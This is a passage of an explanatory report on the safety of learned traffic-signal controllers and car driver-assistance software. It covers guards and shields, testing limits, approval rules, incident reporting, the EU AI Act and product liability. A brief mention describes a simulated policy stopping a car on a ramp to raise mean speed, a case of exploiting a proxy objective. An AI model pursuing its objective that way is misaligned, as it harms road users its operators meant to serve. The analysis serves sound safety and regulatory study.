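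A feasible limit can also cause long queues. The hypothetical main road has room for 60 cars a minute, and 54 arrive. With a two-minute limit and a steady trickle of side-street cars, the main road would get 110 seconds of green in every 125. Only about 53 cars a minute would get through, so the queue would grow until the rush hour ended. With a three-minute limit, about 55 would get through, which is just enough.

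A maximum wait is also a proxy, because it limits the time until a green rather than the time until each driver gets through. Suppose twelve cars are queuing on the side street and the policy gives them the shortest legal green each time the guard forces one. If two cars get through during each green, the last two leave after more than twelve minutes, even though the controller has followed the two-minute rule throughout. A limit on each driver's wait would be better, but it would need detectors that can track individual drivers.

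Where no single limit makes sense, a shield can instead weigh the size of a problem against the cost of interfering. One such shield for traffic signals minimises

λ × interference + (1 − λ) × imbalance

where interference is how often the shield changes the controller's choice, and imbalance is the difference between the numbers of cars waiting in the two directions. In simulation, a learned controller with too little variety in its training ran well for about half the test, then left the main road on red, and traffic froze. The shield got it moving again and changed only 20 of its choices. When λ was too small, though, the shield interfered so often that waiting times rose, because its simple decisions were worse than the trained controller's.

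*Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) extends this approach to cases where the shield's model is wrong. In its case study, a highway accident sent much more traffic onto smaller roads. The unshielded controller let a jam form, while the shield updated its estimates of how traffic behaved and kept vehicles moving through the city.

All of these methods require someone to anticipate the harm and find a way to measure it. A guard at a junction can't limit the traffic that a signal plan diverts onto a residential street if that street has no detector. It also can't help a cyclist the camera misses, because the timer for the maximum wait never starts.

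### When the guard causes the trouble

A conflict monitor can trip when the signals are fine, for example because of a fault in its own sensing circuit. The junction then flashes until someone fixes it. In the United States, drivers treat a flashing red like a stop sign, so they enter the junction more or less one at a time. If one car can enter every three seconds (an invented figure), 20 get through each minute. The queue on the main road described above would grow by at least 34 cars a minute, and pedestrians would have to cross without a walk signal.

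The change to flashing can be dangerous in itself. Florida's transport department (FDOT) requires signals to start flashing immediately after a malfunction, with no clearance interval. A driver travelling at 15 metres per second who is 20 metres from the stop line cannot stop in time. With a normal yellow, the driver would carry on and clear the junction before the cross street got a green. When the signal goes straight to flashing, drivers already stopped on the cross street may pull out immediately.

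An immediate change to flashing still makes sense if two crossing streams both have a green, because vehicles could collide during any delay. For low voltage, which is less urgent, the NEMA standard provides for an orderly change.

*Flashing Operation*, from the Texas transport department (TxDOT), says that a malfunction should produce only red flashes, and that mixing flash types can confuse drivers. A driver on a side street who is used to all-red flashing might pull out in front of a car that has a flashing yellow, expecting it to stop. California's transport department requires the signals to keep flashing even if a technician removes both the controller and the monitor (Caltrans, 2026), so the fallback doesn't depend on the equipment that failed.

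### Training with and without the guard

A guard can also change how a learned policy behaves, especially if the developer adds it after training. Suppose a policy has learned to hold the side street at red for five minutes and then clear the whole queue with one long green. A new two-minute limit forces it to give a green earlier. Few side-street greens in its training began with such a short queue, so it may end this one as soon as it can. Two minutes later the guard has to step in again. The result could be worse than either the original policy or a simple fixed plan, even though both the policy and the guard work as designed.

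The Nashville policy had a milder version of this problem. Its training left out the lower legal maximums, so a guard had to keep correcting it.

Training with the guard in place avoids this mismatch. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, shielded programs performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most cases they learned better. But a program that has always had a guard may never learn to avoid danger by itself. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* presents this as an advantage, because the program can concentrate on its task. However, any change to the guard then effectively changes the controller too, and an engineer who later removes or loosens it may release behaviour that nobody has seen before.

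### Can a person step in?

Operators in some areas can switch signal plans from a control centre, for instance after an accident, according to *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), a guide from MARC, the regional council for Kansas City. In a car with driver assistance, the driver can usually override the software with the pedals. Whether an override prevents harm depends mostly on how quickly the harm happens and whether anyone can see it.

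Conflicting greens can cause a crash within a second or two, so an operator watching a screen can't prevent it. A driver has little more chance of overriding false emergency braking in time. A car braking at 8 m/s² slows by 43 km/h in the 1.5 seconds the driver might take to react. Human override is more useful against gentler errors, such as the slowing that many Tesla drivers cancelled with the accelerator.

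When a controller keeps a side street waiting too long at a red light, an operator has plenty of time to intervene but may not know that anything is wrong. The average delay looks good, the equipment reports no fault, and the waiting driver has no way to contact the control centre. Even conspicuous events can take several minutes to reach operators, as happened on Interstate 24.

A timer for the longest wait could alert operators as well as trigger a guard. Iowa DOT's specification already calls for controllers to log the average delay for each phase and to transmit alarms that the road authority defines. The log would also need to include the longest wait, because an average can hide one driver's long wait among hundreds of others. The alarm threshold has to be high enough to prevent frequent unnecessary alarms. If each of 500 junctions sent one a day, operators would get about one every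 three minutes and would probably start to ignore them.

Operators also need a way to disconnect the learned module without shutting down the junction. A draft communications standard published by the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE) would let a control centre stop a signal controller from exchanging data with an attached application (an "ECLA"). The centre could also check when the application last sent data. A recent message would show that the application was running, but not that its choices were sensible.

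An operator who disconnects the module needs a conventional timing plan to replace it. Road authorities therefore have to keep that plan up to date while the learned policy is running, even though nobody may use it for months. Switching to an outdated plan could help the driver on the side street but cause long queues everywhere else.

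## How are these systems tested, approved and monitored?

Guards and manual overrides act while the software is running. Someone also has to decide beforehand whether it is safe enough to release, and find out afterwards if that decision was wrong. Cars have elaborate standards and approval rules for this, while traffic signals have far fewer, at least for the parts that use machine learning.

### Four standards and one pedestrian

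A car with automatic emergency braking might fail to brake for a pedestrian on a dark street for several reasons, and different standards address them.

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, covers faults in the car, such as water in the camera's connector or a programming error that freezes the braking software. Engineers list the hazards that a fault could create and rate each one by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily people could avoid it. Sudden full braking on a motorway rates badly on all three, since the driver behind has almost no time to react. Hazards with worse ratings require stricter design and testing. For the wet connector, engineers typically add a self-check that switches emergency braking off and warns the driver.

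But the car can also miss the pedestrian when every part works as designed. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers this kind of harm. The cause may be a specification that left something out, such as people wearing reflective strips, or a sensor that performs too poorly in the dark. BSI, the British standards body, lists emergency braking among the functions the standard is meant for. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger a failure, then change the design or restrict when the system operates. They also have to look for dangerous conditions nobody has thought of yet, which is much harder to do systematically. The guidance also covers the period after the car goes on sale. On its page for the 2019 edition, ISO assigns faults to a separate standard, ISO 26262, so a manufacturer needs both.

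If the braking software uses a neural network, the problem may be what the network learned. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to AI in series-production road vehicles, and ISO describes the document's main focus as machine learning. It sets out properties of an AI system that a developer can use to argue that the remaining risk is reasonable. Here, the developer might need to show that the training images included enough people in unusual clothing at night, and that good results on test images carry over to the road.

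UL 4600, an American standard, covers the overall argument that a vehicle is safe. It is for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it doesn't strictly apply to emergency braking, though a car maker could use the same method. The developer makes a claim, such as "the car stops for pedestrians on lit streets at night", and supports it with reasoning and evidence. An independent assessor then looks for gaps, such as evidence that comes only from tests with mannequins in plain dark clothes.

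All four standards are voluntary, although car makers often write ISO 26262 into their suppliers' contracts, and following a standard can support an application for legal approval. ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 don't set a limit on how many pedestrians a car may fail to detect, so the manufacturer has to choose one and justify it. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026, so both may soon change.

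ISO/PAS 8800 is a safety standard for AI in vehicles, such as a network that detects pedestrians. Road infrastructure seems to have no close equivalent, even for a similar network on a pole at a junction. ISO excludes the development of AI that isn't part of the vehicle, although it suggests using the document as a reference where no other guidance exists. The signal standards cover the controller and the lamps, and a learned module that left someone waiting for ten minutes would still meet them.

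### Thirty million kilometres

Manufacturers can't replace safety arguments with test driving when the harms are rare, because showing that the car is safe would take an impractical amount of driving.

Suppose harmful events happen at random, at a constant rate of λ per kilometre. The probability of driving *n* kilometres without one is e^(−λ*n*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

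e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

To show that a car causes fewer than one harmful event per 10 million kilometres, the manufacturer needs 30 million kilometres of driving without any. A hundred test cars that each cover 400 km a day would take about two years to drive that far. If one event happens, the total needed rises to about 47 million kilometres.

Even a good system will often fail this test. If its true rate is one event per 20 million kilometres, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance (e^(−1.5)) of completing 30 million kilometres without an event. The formula also assumes that the test roads resemble the roads customers use and that the software stays the same. A manufacturer that retrains the network after 20 million kilometres can't strictly count any of those kilometres towards the new version's test.

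Frequent harms are much easier to test for. A signal with a 90-second cycle completes 960 cycles a day. To show that fewer than one cycle in 10,000 leaves a pedestrian waiting more than three minutes, a tester needs 30,000 cycles without such a wait, or about a month at one junction. In practice it would take longer, because bad cycles tend to cluster. A road authority could feasibly run that test for every new version of the software, provided it measures how long pedestrians wait.

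### From the simulator to the street

Developers usually do most of their testing in simulation, where crashes hurt no one. The results are only as reliable as the simulation is accurate, and often nobody has checked its accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) models a real junction in Kuwait, using its actual layout and measured hourly traffic. But the researchers left several settings at the simulator's defaults and had no data on real queues and delays to compare with the simulated ones.

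In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) measured how signal controllers perform when the simulator used to train them is a poor match for the road. They trained controllers in one simulator and ran them in another, which stood in for the road. First they adjusted the two simulators until the same controller gave average travel times within about 19 seconds of each other on all ten road networks. Then they introduced problems into the second simulator, some of which lengthened the average journey by hundreds or thousands of seconds.

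On a network of 16 junctions in Hangzhou, the average journey under the learned controller took 355 seconds in the training simulator and 359 in the other simulator. The detailed results appear to show this rising to about 450 seconds with 20% of the detectors dead and about 825 with half of them dead. Under a fixed timing plan, which needs no detectors, the average was about 559 seconds. If those readings are right, the learned controller still did much better than the fixed plan when 20% of the detectors were dead, but much worse when half were. Failures on this scale do happen. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway detectors in which a quarter reported no data.

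Delay caused the largest loss in performance. Where a junction shows drivers a countdown before the lights change, the controller's decision may take effect 20 to 60 seconds later, when the queues are different. Two methods that predict the traffic at that later moment recovered most of the loss, while training with the delay alone recovered little. When detectors failed, even the best remedy tended to leave traffic worse off than no remedy.

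One result is mildly reassuring about guards that engineers add after training. When Al Rafi and colleagues imposed realistic rules on the order of greens only in the second simulator, the loss in performance was among the smallest, and filtering out forbidden choices reduced it further. However, they measured average travel time, not the longest wait. *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* avoids this mismatch between training and testing in its simulation of the German town of Lemgo by enforcing the legal and safety rules during training.

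A more realistic simulator wouldn't fix a bad objective. Al Rafi and colleagues also scored their controllers on goals that differed from the training reward, including some that heavily weighted emissions, near-collisions or fairness between approaches. On every network, the controllers did worse than one trained directly on the goal being scored.

These experiments probably understate some problems, because the second simulator is more like the first than a real street is, and neither contained pedestrians. They probably overstate others, because the researchers chose some of the faults to be extreme. The researchers also ran each combination only once.

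### Approval, and the update that follows

In countries that apply the United Nations vehicle regulations, including the EU's members, Britain and Japan, a new model needs approval before it goes on sale. An authority checks sample vehicles and the manufacturer's documents, and its approval covers every car of that type. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the regulator, NHTSA, investigates problems after the cars are on sale, as it did with Tesla and Honda over false braking.

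UN Regulation No. 152 covers emergency braking in cars and vans. It includes track tests with vehicle and pedestrian targets, and the manufacturer must also show that the system avoids braking when no collision is imminent. UN Regulation No. 171, adopted in 2024, covers systems that continuously assist with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. A few track tests can't cover every situation such a system might meet, so the approval authority also audits the manufacturer's safety analysis. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the cars in use and report safety-critical events.

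Approval would mean little if the manufacturer could replace the software the next day. UN Regulation No. 156 therefore requires an audited process for managing updates. The manufacturer must:

- keep a record of which software versions belong to which approved vehicles
- assess before each update whether it affects an approved function
- go back to the authority if the approval no longer covers the changed car
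- make sure that a failed update leaves the car in a safe state.

The difficult step in updating a learned module is assessing the change. In conventional software, an engineer can compare the old and new code and see that only the warning chime has changed. Retraining a network can alter all of its weights, so the engineer has to infer the effect from tests. If those tests use the same mannequins as before, the new version can pass them all even if it has become worse at detecting someone wearing reflective strips.

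An update also changes many cars at once and in the same way. Human drivers make different mistakes, so a misleading shadow under a bridge might fool one in a thousand. If a network misreads that shadow, every car running the same version may misread it in similar light.

A million cars that each drive 15,000 km a year cover about 41 million kilometres a day, more than the entire 30-million-kilometre test. If an update causes one harmful event per 10 million kilometres, the manufacturer couldn't realistically have found the problem on a test track, but the update will cause about four events on the first day. Releasing it to 1% of the cars first would cut that to about one event every 24 days. The manufacturer would then need about 73 days to collect 30 million kilometres, and would have to resist sending the update to everyone sooner.

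Signal software has no comparable international approval scheme, so checks on an update depend mostly on the contract and on the road authority's own engineers. The Nashville team set its own procedure, a month-long trial of each new version of its speed-limit software.

### Writing down what the software is for

A road authority can't check a machine-learning module it doesn't know it has. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) tries to address this. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, wrote it with other US agencies and counterparts in Australia and five other countries. Operational technology means computers that control physical processes, and the guidance gives automated traffic flow as an example.

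CISA and its partners advise operators to demand contracts that require vendors to disclose any built-in AI and explain how it works. Vendors should also warn operators if they discover that the AI can act inappropriately, and operators should be able to switch it off. Operators should keep an inventory of AI components, log their inputs and outputs, and set thresholds for returning to conventional control. This advice suits signal software quite well, especially where machine learning is added as an upgrade to an existing system.

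The guidance advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop. This suits traffic lights poorly because nobody can approve every light change in a city, so operators would have to rely on automatic limits and alarms. The guidance also says that current technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing. It is voluntary, and because it defines safety as physical safety, an operator could follow all of it without considering how long people wait to cross.

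Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020, the Dutch government runs a national one, and some registers list traffic signals. An entry typically describes the software's purpose, its data and whom to contact. Residents can at least learn that the software exists, but if its stated purpose is "better traffic flow", they can't tell whether that includes pedestrians.

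*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed that developers write documents called Reward Reports before deployment, so that regulators and other people affected can discuss what a system should optimise. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a form that the owner keeps updating. The form records what the reward contains and why, which other measures the owner watches, known failures, who is affected and how they can object. A changelog records each revision and the reason for it.

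Their traffic example is an invented deployment by California's transport department on State Route 24, near Oakland and Berkeley. A learned policy recommends accelerations and lanes to connected automated cars so that they smooth out stop-and-go waves near an exit. Its reward is

25 − |25 − *v*| − 0.1 × Σ max(1 − *hᵢ*, 0)

where *v* is the overall traffic speed in metres per second and *hᵢ* is the gap, in seconds, between controlled car *i* and the car ahead.

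A reward formula this short is easy to check. It deducts 0.05 points when a car follows only half a second behind another, the same as when traffic slows by 0.05 metres per second. The policy would therefore score higher by letting one car tailgate if that raised the overall speed by even 0.1 metres per second. An outside engineer could report this misweighting to the department before anyone drove on the road, but only if the department had published the formula.

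The invented changelog describes how a different problem comes to light in 2021:

- In February, the system performs worse on the road than in simulation. The team decides that its simulated stretch of freeway was too short and extends it from 500 to 800 metres.
- In April, officials report that the system is slowing diesel vehicles near the exit. They start to monitor diesel traffic but leave the reward alone, because neither accidents nor drivers' complaints have increased.
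- In May, they note a significant fall in diesel traffic and congestion at the exit, and again change nothing.
- In June, the cities call an emergency meeting after a surge of complaints about diesel vehicles on residential streets near Emeryville, a neighbouring city.

The monitoring had detected the problem by May, but a fall in diesel congestion at the exit could look like good news without information that only residents could provide. The agreement also gave Oakland and Berkeley regular meetings with the state and the right to contest the system's performance, while Emeryville had neither. Once people complained, the record helped officials find the cause quickly. Gilbert and colleagues made up the case, so it illustrates how such a record could work but isn't evidence that one has prevented harm.

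### Who would notice?

Real reporting systems also depend on someone recognising the harm and connecting it with the software, and most of them start with a crash.

In the United States, manufacturers must report certain crashes that involve automated driving, or driver assistance that controls both steering and speed, under an order NHTSA first issued in 2021. Crashes involving driver assistance have to be reported only if they are fairly serious, for example if an airbag inflates. The order doesn't cover automatic emergency braking on its own. Drivers can also file defect complaints about any function, though they seldom report hazards that the car missed.

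The EU regulates cars mainly through its vehicle-approval rules and has separate arrangements for other AI systems. Once the relevant part of the AI Act applies, providers of "high-risk" systems must report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious injury, serious damage to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Whether a signal controller counts as high-risk is a separate legal question.

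The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation, and a similar monitor from the OECD record harms from any kind of AI. They rely mostly on news reports, so they usually include an event only if a journalist found it interesting and knew that AI was involved.

| Event | US crash order | US defect complaints | EU reporting duties | AI incident databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious crash while driver assistance controls steering and speed | Yes | If someone complains | Yes, under vehicle rules | If the press covers it |
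| False emergency braking, no crash | No | If the driver complains | Generally no | Rarely |
| Death linked to a learned signal controller | No | No | If the system counts as high-risk | If the press mentions AI |
| Pedestrian waits ten minutes to cross | No | No | No | Very unlikely |
| Signal plan sends traffic down a residential street | No | No | No | Unlikely |

The last two rows list the harms that a poor proxy objective is most likely to cause, and none of these channels is set up to record them. If a resident phones the city about a long wait at a crossing, the city might send a technician, who finds that the push button works and closes the complaint. Even if fifty people report similar waits at different junctions, nobody will see a pattern unless the city compares the complaints with the dates of software updates.

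Excess waiting is easier to record than diverted traffic. Many modern signal controllers can log the exact time of each pedestrian button press and each change of lights, so a city could calculate every wait between a press and the next walk signal. It could then publish the longest waits for each junction and software version. The log would still miss people who don't press the button, and those who give up and cross on red. Measuring diverted traffic requires earlier counts from streets that have no signals.

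## What does the law require of an optimiser not sold as AI?

None of the main reporting schemes would record a ten-minute wait at a crossing, but the law may still require a supplier to check for dangers before selling the software. In the EU, that depends on whether the software, whatever it is called, is an "AI system" under the AI Act and, if so, whether it is "high-risk".

### When is an optimiser an AI system?

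Under the Act, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the full definition. The rest of it excludes very little traffic software. The system must have some autonomy and an objective, which may be implicit, and it may adapt after installation but doesn't have to.

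A policy trained by reinforcement learning clearly qualifies as an AI system under the Act. A recital leaves out software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, which clearly excludes a fixed-time plan. SCOOT falls somewhere between the two because people wrote its traffic model and search procedure, but the software works out the individual timings.

The Commission's separate February 2025 guidelines on the definition count search and optimisation among the techniques that can make software an AI system. But they exclude systems that speed up or approximate well-established optimisation methods, even if those systems use machine learning, because they don't go beyond basic data processing. Many years of established use is one sign that a system belongs in this group. Engineers have used SCOOT for over four decades, so there is a good argument that it falls outside the Act.

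A version with a learned forecast is harder to classify. One example of an excluded system is a satellite network that uses machine learning to predict demand and allocate bandwidth, with results similar to established methods. The supplier of SCOOT 8 AI could argue that its product is comparable, but it also advertises shorter journeys than under current systems, which makes it harder to claim similar results.

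The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, adds to the uncertainty. It lists codes for the kinds of AI that an assessment body is competent to check, and one covers AI systems based on search and optimisation. That code would be odd if no optimiser could ever be an AI system, although its inclusion doesn't widen the definition.

The distinction makes little sense for a driver stuck on a side street. A conventional optimiser and a learned policy that both minimise total vehicle delay could hold that driver for the same ten minutes, and perhaps only the learned one would come under the Act. The distinction is easier to defend from a regulator's point of view, since a written formula is easier to inspect than a neural network.

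### What makes it a safety component?

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. In road traffic, that means AI that serves as a safety component in managing or operating the traffic. Since the 2026 amendment, a part can qualify under either of two tests:

- **Purpose:** the supplier intends the part "to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety" of people, or risks to property.
- **Failure:** the part's "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people's health and safety, or property.

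New paragraphs in Article 6 deal with optimisers. AI "solely used for non-safety related aspects" of performance optimisation, convenience and similar functions isn't a safety component. However, it still counts as one if its failure would endanger health and safety. (This second rule doesn't mention property, although the definition does, so an optimiser whose failure could only damage property might escape.)

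The European Commission illustrates the failure test with a household gas boiler. AI meant to make the boiler's combustion more efficient is still a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. AI that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because its failure would leave people cold or with a higher bill.

The failure test applies more clearly to a system that misreads the road than to one with a bad objective. The Commission's draft lists false positives and false negatives, late outputs and drifting performance as possible failures. A lane-keeping network that follows a crack in the road instead of a lane marking has plainly failed. The simulated policy that stopped a car on the ramp to raise the mean speed hadn't failed in any of these ways, because it did what its developers had trained it to do. The list isn't exhaustive, so one could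 call a harmful decision an incorrect output, but a supplier could reply that the output was correct for the objective the customer had approved.

The draft also excludes inconvenience that doesn't involve a safety hazard, so a long wait at a red light counts only if it creates a danger, for example because people give up and cross on red. That link is plausible, but somebody would have to show it for the system in question.

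### Do the draft guidelines fit together?

The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, after missing its 2 February deadline, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The consultation closed in July. As of 20 November 2026, the Commission hadn't adopted a final version, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Even the final guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

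The draft's examples of high-risk AI in road traffic include a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights, a more elaborate system that exchanges data with road users and gives some of them priority, and a translation tool for control-room staff and drivers. Under the draft, a platform that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering any change is not high-risk.

These examples are fairly clear, but the reasoning behind them is less so. Under the draft, "optimisation-oriented" systems aren't safety components unless they directly protect people or infrastructure. Most adaptive signals exist to reduce delay, so on that principle they would be exempt. The European Commission nevertheless treats adjusting the lights as a way of limiting physical harm. The draft describes improved traffic flow as a key advantage of the system that gives some road users priority, but labels that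 system high-risk because a malfunction could, for example, cause gridlock, block an ambulance or make crashes more likely.

That justification is the failure test, which the same chapter appears to rule out. Under that chapter, AI in critical infrastructure is a safety component only if it performs one of six listed safety functions. Under the chapter on regulated products, such as the gas boiler, AI is a safety component if it meets either the purpose test or the failure test. The same is true under the amended Act, and its new rule on dangerous failures covers the whole Act. Parliament and the Council adopted that rule after the Commission had published its draft, so the Commission will probably need to revise the chapter on critical infrastructure.

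The draft also treats similar facts differently. It exempts flow analytics partly because traffic systems can function without it. But it classes a system that detects heavy vehicles on weak bridges as high-risk, while noting that the bridge can be managed without that system. So whether a system is dispensable can't by itself determine whether it is high-risk.

The draft also focuses on the "physical integrity" of infrastructure, which suits a bridge better than a junction. A badly timed signal can lead to someone's death without damaging the signal or the road. The Act's own definition is better suited to traffic because it directly covers danger to people.

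According to the draft, an assessment should consider whether another system could prevent the harm. A conflict monitor would prevent conflicting greens, so a learned module that requested them might not endanger anyone. But the monitor wouldn't prevent a queue from spilling back onto a motorway or trapping an ambulance. If an assessor counted it as a backup for every failure, the duties might not apply to a junction where these harms could still occur.

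The draft covers only road authorities and operators that a member state has designated as critical entities, meaning organisations whose services are essential to society or the economy. This restriction is the Commission's interpretation of the Act, which refers to the definition of critical infrastructure in the EU directive on critical entities. Under this reading, the same software could be high-risk in a capital city but not in a nearby town. The draft also excludes public bodies for which traffic management isn't an essential part of their general activity, an exemption many small councils could claim.

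### Three products under the rules

The table gives the most likely results if the Commission keeps its restriction to critical entities.

| Product | AI system? | Safety component? | Do the high-risk duties apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy that sets signal timings | Yes | Probably | If the operator is a designated critical entity |
| Learned tool that only recommends timings | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
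| Lane-keeping module with a neural network | Yes | Yes | Not directly; vehicle law applies |

The supplier of a live signal optimiser would say that its purpose is to reduce delay. The Act takes the intended purpose from sales material as well as technical documents, so a brochure that promises fewer crashes would weaken that argument. The failure test is harder to avoid, because a module that keeps a motorway exit on red could cause a queue on the motorway, where drivers approach at high speed. A stored fallback plan wouldn't help if the module kept sending bad plans on time.

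Learned detectors raise the same issue, even when the rest of the controller follows written rules. If a camera miscounts waiting cyclists, the cyclists may just wait longer. But some crossings hold traffic until a detector registers that everyone has left the road. If that detector misses a pedestrian, the person could still be in front of a car when its light turns green, so the failure test would probably cover the detector.

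Google's Green Light is a recommendation tool that suggests timing changes for city engineers to accept or reject. It closely resembles the exempt analytics platform. But the exemption can't rest only on an engineer's review, because under the Commission's draft, human involvement doesn't change a system's intended purpose. The exemption seems to depend on whether the system itself triggers a change.

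The exemption is therefore easy to lose. Suppose a city has been approving 200 recommendations a week, then writes a script that sends them all straight to the controllers. Under the draft, a system split into several parts is assessed as a whole if the parts together serve a high-risk purpose. The recommendation software and the script would together be a live signal optimiser, even though neither is one alone.

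If a recommendation tool fell within the road traffic category, its supplier could still use a filter in the Act for AI that poses no significant risk. The filter covers AI that performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improves work a person has completed. A tool that suggests a small change to an engineer's existing plan might qualify. The supplier would have to document its assessment and register the system. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the filter could be narrower than many suppliers expect.

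A lane-keeping module that steers a car back when it is about to leave the road meets the purpose test. One that keeps the car centred for the driver's comfort might not, but it meets the failure test because a malfunction could steer the car into oncoming traffic. New car models also need approval from an outside authority, which is the other condition for treating AI in a regulated product as high-risk.

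But the label has little direct effect on the car maker. The Act puts motor vehicle laws, along with some other product laws, on a separate list known as Section B, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains. For AI in these products, the Act's classification rule applies but almost none of its duties do. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under the vehicle laws. Parliament and the Council expect those laws to incorporate equivalent requirements "in due course", with no date for cars. Until then, the maker of a lane-keeping module must satisfy the existing vehicle-approval rules, which already cover many of the same dangers.

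### What high-risk status adds, and when

Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) lists duties for the supplier of a high-risk system, including managing its risks, checking the quality of its data and registering the system. The supplier must also keep technical documentation, build in automatic logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. The operator's duties include monitoring the system and keeping its logs for at least six months.

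For a signal optimiser, the risk assessment is probably the most useful of these duties. It must cover foreseeable dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights when the system is used as intended. A supplier would therefore have to consider whether the optimiser's objective makes pedestrians wait so long that they cross on red, even if nothing malfunctions. The failure test decides whether the duties apply, but it doesn't limit what the assessment has to examine.

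The Act makes three exceptions for critical infrastructure, all of which affect people outside the control room. Public bodies normally have to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, including who is likely to be affected, but not if the system runs critical infrastructure. People affected by certain decisions have a right to an explanation, but not when the decision is based on one of these systems. Suppliers register these systems with national authorities instead of in the EU-wide database, which is public for most other uses.

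The duties apply to road traffic systems from 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028, though it matters less for cars because most of the duties don't apply to them directly. Parliament and the Council postponed both dates partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a page its research service updates, the European standards bodies had published only one standard by October 2026, on quality management.

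A supplier that sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date can go on selling identical units without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A city could therefore buy a learned optimiser in 2029 that doesn't have to comply until August 2030, provided the supplier had sold the first unit of that model by 1 December 2027. The regulation doesn't specify whether retraining a network on new data counts as changing its design, which matters a good deal for software that suppliers update remotely.

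### Was it right to narrow the definition?

The European Parliament and Council argue that the old definition was too unclear for suppliers to apply and risked putting heavy duties on AI that posed little danger. This concern is reasonable because almost any part of a traffic system contributes to safety at least indirectly, including the software that schedules repairs. If a small supplier had to prepare a full risk file for a dashboard, it might decide not to sell one, and the city would keep using older timings that could be worse for everyone.

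The argument against narrowing the test to a product's intended purpose is that the supplier decides that purpose. An optimiser's most characteristic harms are unintended, so the test would tend to miss them. Suppliers also make the initial classification, so a company that honestly believes its product only reduces delay may never check the longest pedestrian wait, and no authority will have a reason to ask about it.

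The amendment probably changed less than either side might suggest. It left the failure test in the definition and repeated it in Article 6, so a supplier can't avoid the rules by calling a dangerous product an efficiency tool. The Commission's draft had already excluded pure optimisation from the purpose test before the amendment passed. The restriction to critical entities would exempt far more traffic signal software than the new definition does, but it comes from non-binding guidelines that the Commission can still change.

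### If somebody is hurt in the EU

Compensation depends on whether a product was defective and whether the defect caused harm. The new EU Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, doesn't require an injured person to prove negligence. It treats software as a product whether or not it contains AI, so the same rules apply to suppliers of conventional and learned optimisers.

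A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects in its later updates. Under the older rules, the manufacturer could more easily argue that the product had been safe when it left the factory.

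Suppose a car brakes hard for a shadow and a motorcyclist behind it is injured. The motorcyclist has no access to the sensor recordings or the network's scores. Under the directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claim looks plausible, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect if the car obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the motorcyclist may need to show only that a defect was likely.

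Missed hazards are harder to judge, since no car detects everyone. A manufacturer can generally defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The manufacturer of a new car would find it difficult to argue this about a failure to detect pedestrians wearing reflective strips, because Kidd and Spivey have published test results on that problem.

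The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not lost time or a noisier street. If a pedestrian crosses on red after waiting ten minutes and a car hits them, they might argue that the signal wasn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. The supplier would answer that the pedestrian chose to cross, and a court could reduce the compensation or reject the claim.

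### Defects and immunity in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law. In many states, a person claiming that a design is defective must show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. Courts in other states ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and some combine the two approaches. Courts generally treat software inside a car as part of the car, but they disagree about whether software sold separately is a product. The liability of a supplier of cloud-based signal timings is therefore less certain than that of a car maker.

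The clothing tests show how the alternative-design approach might work. The Subaru did far better than the Honda and the Mazda, which suggests that a better design was feasible. Honda and Mazda could respond that the Subaru's system has drawbacks the tests didn't measure, such as more false braking. A jury would have to weigh false braking against failures to brake, much as the developer did when choosing a threshold.

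Lawsuits are separate from the federal recall system. NHTSA looks for defects that pose an unreasonable risk to safety across a whole group of vehicles, and it doesn't award compensation. A driver can therefore sue over a crash even if NHTSA has closed its investigation, and the jury's verdict for Honda in the class action doesn't prevent a recall.

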